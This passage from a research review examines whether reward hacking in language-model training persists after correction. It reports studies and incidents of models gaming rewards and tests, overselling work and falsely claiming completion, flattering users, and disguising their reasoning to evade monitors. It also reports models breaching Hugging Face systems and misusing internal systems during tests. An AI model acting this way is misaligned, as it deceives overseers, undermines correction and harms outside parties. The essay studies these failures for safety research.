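GPT-4.1 also cheated in more than a quarter of the serious cases before this training. Some other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded without fine-tuning in more than half of the scenarios that required both serious harm and evasion. Several others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, did so less than 10% of the time, though they may have recognised the scenarios as tests.

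### Whether correction removes the behaviour

Gleave is concerned about correction because a penalty can only apply to cheating that someone detects, so it also raises the relative reward for undetected cheating.

Suppose a policy facing a hard task gives an honest but incomplete answer 50% of the time, cheats openly 49% of the time and cheats in a hidden way 1% of the time. The honest answer scores 0.2 and successful cheating scores 1. The developer notices the open cheating and reduces its score to 0. The new best policy is given by the exp(r/β) formula, with β = 0.2 and the current policy as the starting policy.

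| Hidden cheating at the start | Share of hidden cheating detected | Open cheating after correction | Hidden cheating after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 15% | 45% |
| 1% | Half | 25% | 6% |
| 1 in a million | None | 27% | 0.008% |

In the first case, the developer would see cheating fall from 49% to 15%, while total cheating actually rose from 50% to 59%. In the other two, correction mostly works. The outcome depends on how often the policy already hides its cheating and how good the checks are, so early correction should be safer than late correction.

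Something like the first case has happened in practice, and it is close to what Gleave feared. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can monitor it for signs of cheating. Rogero cites a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which found that including such a monitor in the reward can lead models to disguise their reasoning and keep cheating.

Models can also produce misleading reasoning when nobody penalises it. Golechha and colleagues found that a KL penalty sometimes led a model to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. Restraining the optimiser in this way can therefore make exploits harder to notice.

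Further training on good examples may fix only the situations those examples cover. According to Rogero, RLHF in Anthropic's study removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure computer code, which is known to cause broad misbehaviour, and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard tests, but still misbehaved if a prompt resembled the original coding data, for instance by asking for an answer as a Python string.

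Mixing good and bad examples had a similar effect. When insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions but 25% of those in the coding format. After inoculation prompting, a prompt similar in form to the training prompt could also trigger misbehaviour, even if it had the opposite meaning.

Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies given examples, and the problem was smaller when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. Reinforcement learning normally trains on the model's own outputs, which often include reasoning. The good examples in their study left the behaviour uncorrected in some contexts, rather than teaching the models to evade a penalty. The practical result for a developer is much the same, because the behaviour remains but the usual tests don't detect it.

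Jose and Stastny give another reason not to rely on how a model describes itself. They tried to inoculate Llama in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then endorsed this idea, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

### What commercial pressure has fixed

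The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a real case involving rewards based on human judgement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

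OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new signal from users' ratings probably increased the flattery, because ratings can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of past conversations also contributed.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and users' feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later decided to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release and to add tests for flattery.

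This mostly fits Greenblatt's prediction, since the fault was visible and OpenAI fixed it within days. But commercial signals also contributed to the release, since OpenAI let users' approval in trials outweigh its expert testers' doubts. The case also doesn't show whether the flattery could have been trained out of the new model, because OpenAI went back to an older one, much like the rollback Gleave had proposed.

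A less serious case shows that an exploit can outlast the reward that produced it. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the habit spread beyond that personality. Rogero adds that OpenAI reinforced the habit by training later models on some of the resulting answers.

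OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than the previous model did. The exploit did no serious harm, but a dangerous behaviour could pass from one model to the next in the same way, and might be harder to spot than frequent mentions of goblins.

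By April 2026, Greenblatt was more worried about rewarded cheating. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, claimed to have finished when they hadn't, and cheated on very difficult tasks. Greenblatt thought training had probably rewarded this behaviour, which then carried over into ordinary use. The models seemed to be trying to appear successful. Greenblatt saw no sign of deliberate sabotage, but thought the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it.

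Greenblatt still expected commercial pressure to fix the more noticeable faults, and gave a 70% chance that these particular ones would be greatly reduced within a year. But Greenblatt thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks that are very hard to check. Companies also choose training methods whose models behave well in use, which favours any model that cheats in training and hides the tendency elsewhere. Commercial pressure could therefore select for the hiding that Gleave described.

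Some failures in 2026 harmed outsiders before anyone fixed them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said the models were looking for a solution to the test problem. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic published an account of three incidents in its own cybersecurity tests.

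Rogero's review reports that OpenAI's models had been misusing one of the company's internal systems for more than two months before a crash revealed it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to misuse the system. These events suggest that reward hacking can do more than make a model less useful. A capable model trying hard to pass a test can do a lot of damage even if it isn't hostile.

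### How far this carries over to learned reward models

The coding studies and the 2026 incidents mostly concern verifiable rewards or tests with fixed answers. None of them involved training a policy in the ordinary way against a reward model fitted to human preferences, letting it exploit a flaw, and then checking for wider misbehaviour.

The most relevant difference may be whether an exploit looks like misconduct. A model that defeats a unit test can usually detect that its program doesn't work, whereas writing more lists because the reward model overrates them isn't obviously wrong. Results from inoculation prompting suggest that this matters, because the method left the cheating in place and changed only whether it counted as forbidden. If so, exploits of length or format are probably as benign as Greenblatt supposed. Flattery, invented evidence and false claims of success are more worrying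 because they are recognisably dishonest.

Some experiments come closer to learned rewards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study, trained reasoning models with graders that rewarded wrong answers in narrow subjects such as health. It found significant misalignment in many subjects, and substantially more in models without safety training. A reward model that consistently preferred convincing falsehoods would push a policy in the same direction, but real reward models are wrong much less consistently.

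*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues that used a language model as the grader. In that study, reinforcement learning caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on a matching number of examples, and even rewards that seemed harmless could cause misalignment. The second finding weakens the argument that only recognisable misconduct spreads.

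Puri and Prakash examined whether an error can spread within a reward model. They took a leading reward model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers in which the harmful answer was marked as preferred. Before this training, the model never scored the harmful answer higher in their tests. Afterwards, it did so in 86% to 97% of pairs from seven other fields, such as law and home safety. Its score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to about 79, so a developer who looked at the overall score could easily miss the change.

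This matters for refitting a reward model to new human judgements. If a policy's answers mislead people about medicine, the wrong labels they give could also make the reward model score legal advice less accurately. But Puri and Prakash reversed every label, whereas ordinary mistakes would be mixed with correct labels. They also didn't train a policy against the damaged model.

Greenblatt also expected RLHF to degrade gradually as the reward model gets worse, which would give developers time to respond. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that a small error in the reward can instead cause a sudden change in the best policy. For example, if an honest style has a true reward of 1.00 and a manipulative style has 0.99, overrating the manipulative style by 0.02 makes it the best choice. A KL penalty makes the change gradual, but the change can still be sharp if the penalty is weak.

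### What would settle the dispute

Greenblatt's original view best fits the visible failures of learned rewards. Flattery and goblins made products worse, people noticed, and OpenAI acted. Yudelson and Ivanov's results also show that a model can cheat constantly without becoming broadly misaligned.

Gleave's view has better support where people can't easily see the fault. Models have disguised their reasoning when a monitor affected their reward, and have kept misbehaving in contexts that correction didn't cover. Greenblatt's later concern about tasks that are hard to check narrows the disagreement. But nobody has shown that exploiting an ordinary reward model creates a component that deliberately works against its trainers.

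To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a policy against a reward model with a known flaw, such as rewarding flattery or unsupported claims, and another copy against a corrected version. Once the first copy had learned the exploit, they would correct its reward model with fresh human judgements and continue training until both copies performed the same on standard tests. They would then compare the copies on unrelated tasks, in contexts similar to the original training, and in situations where cheating would be hard to detect. Repeating the experiment with exploits that don't look dishonest, and with more capable policies that reason about their graders, would show which kinds of exploit have lasting effects.
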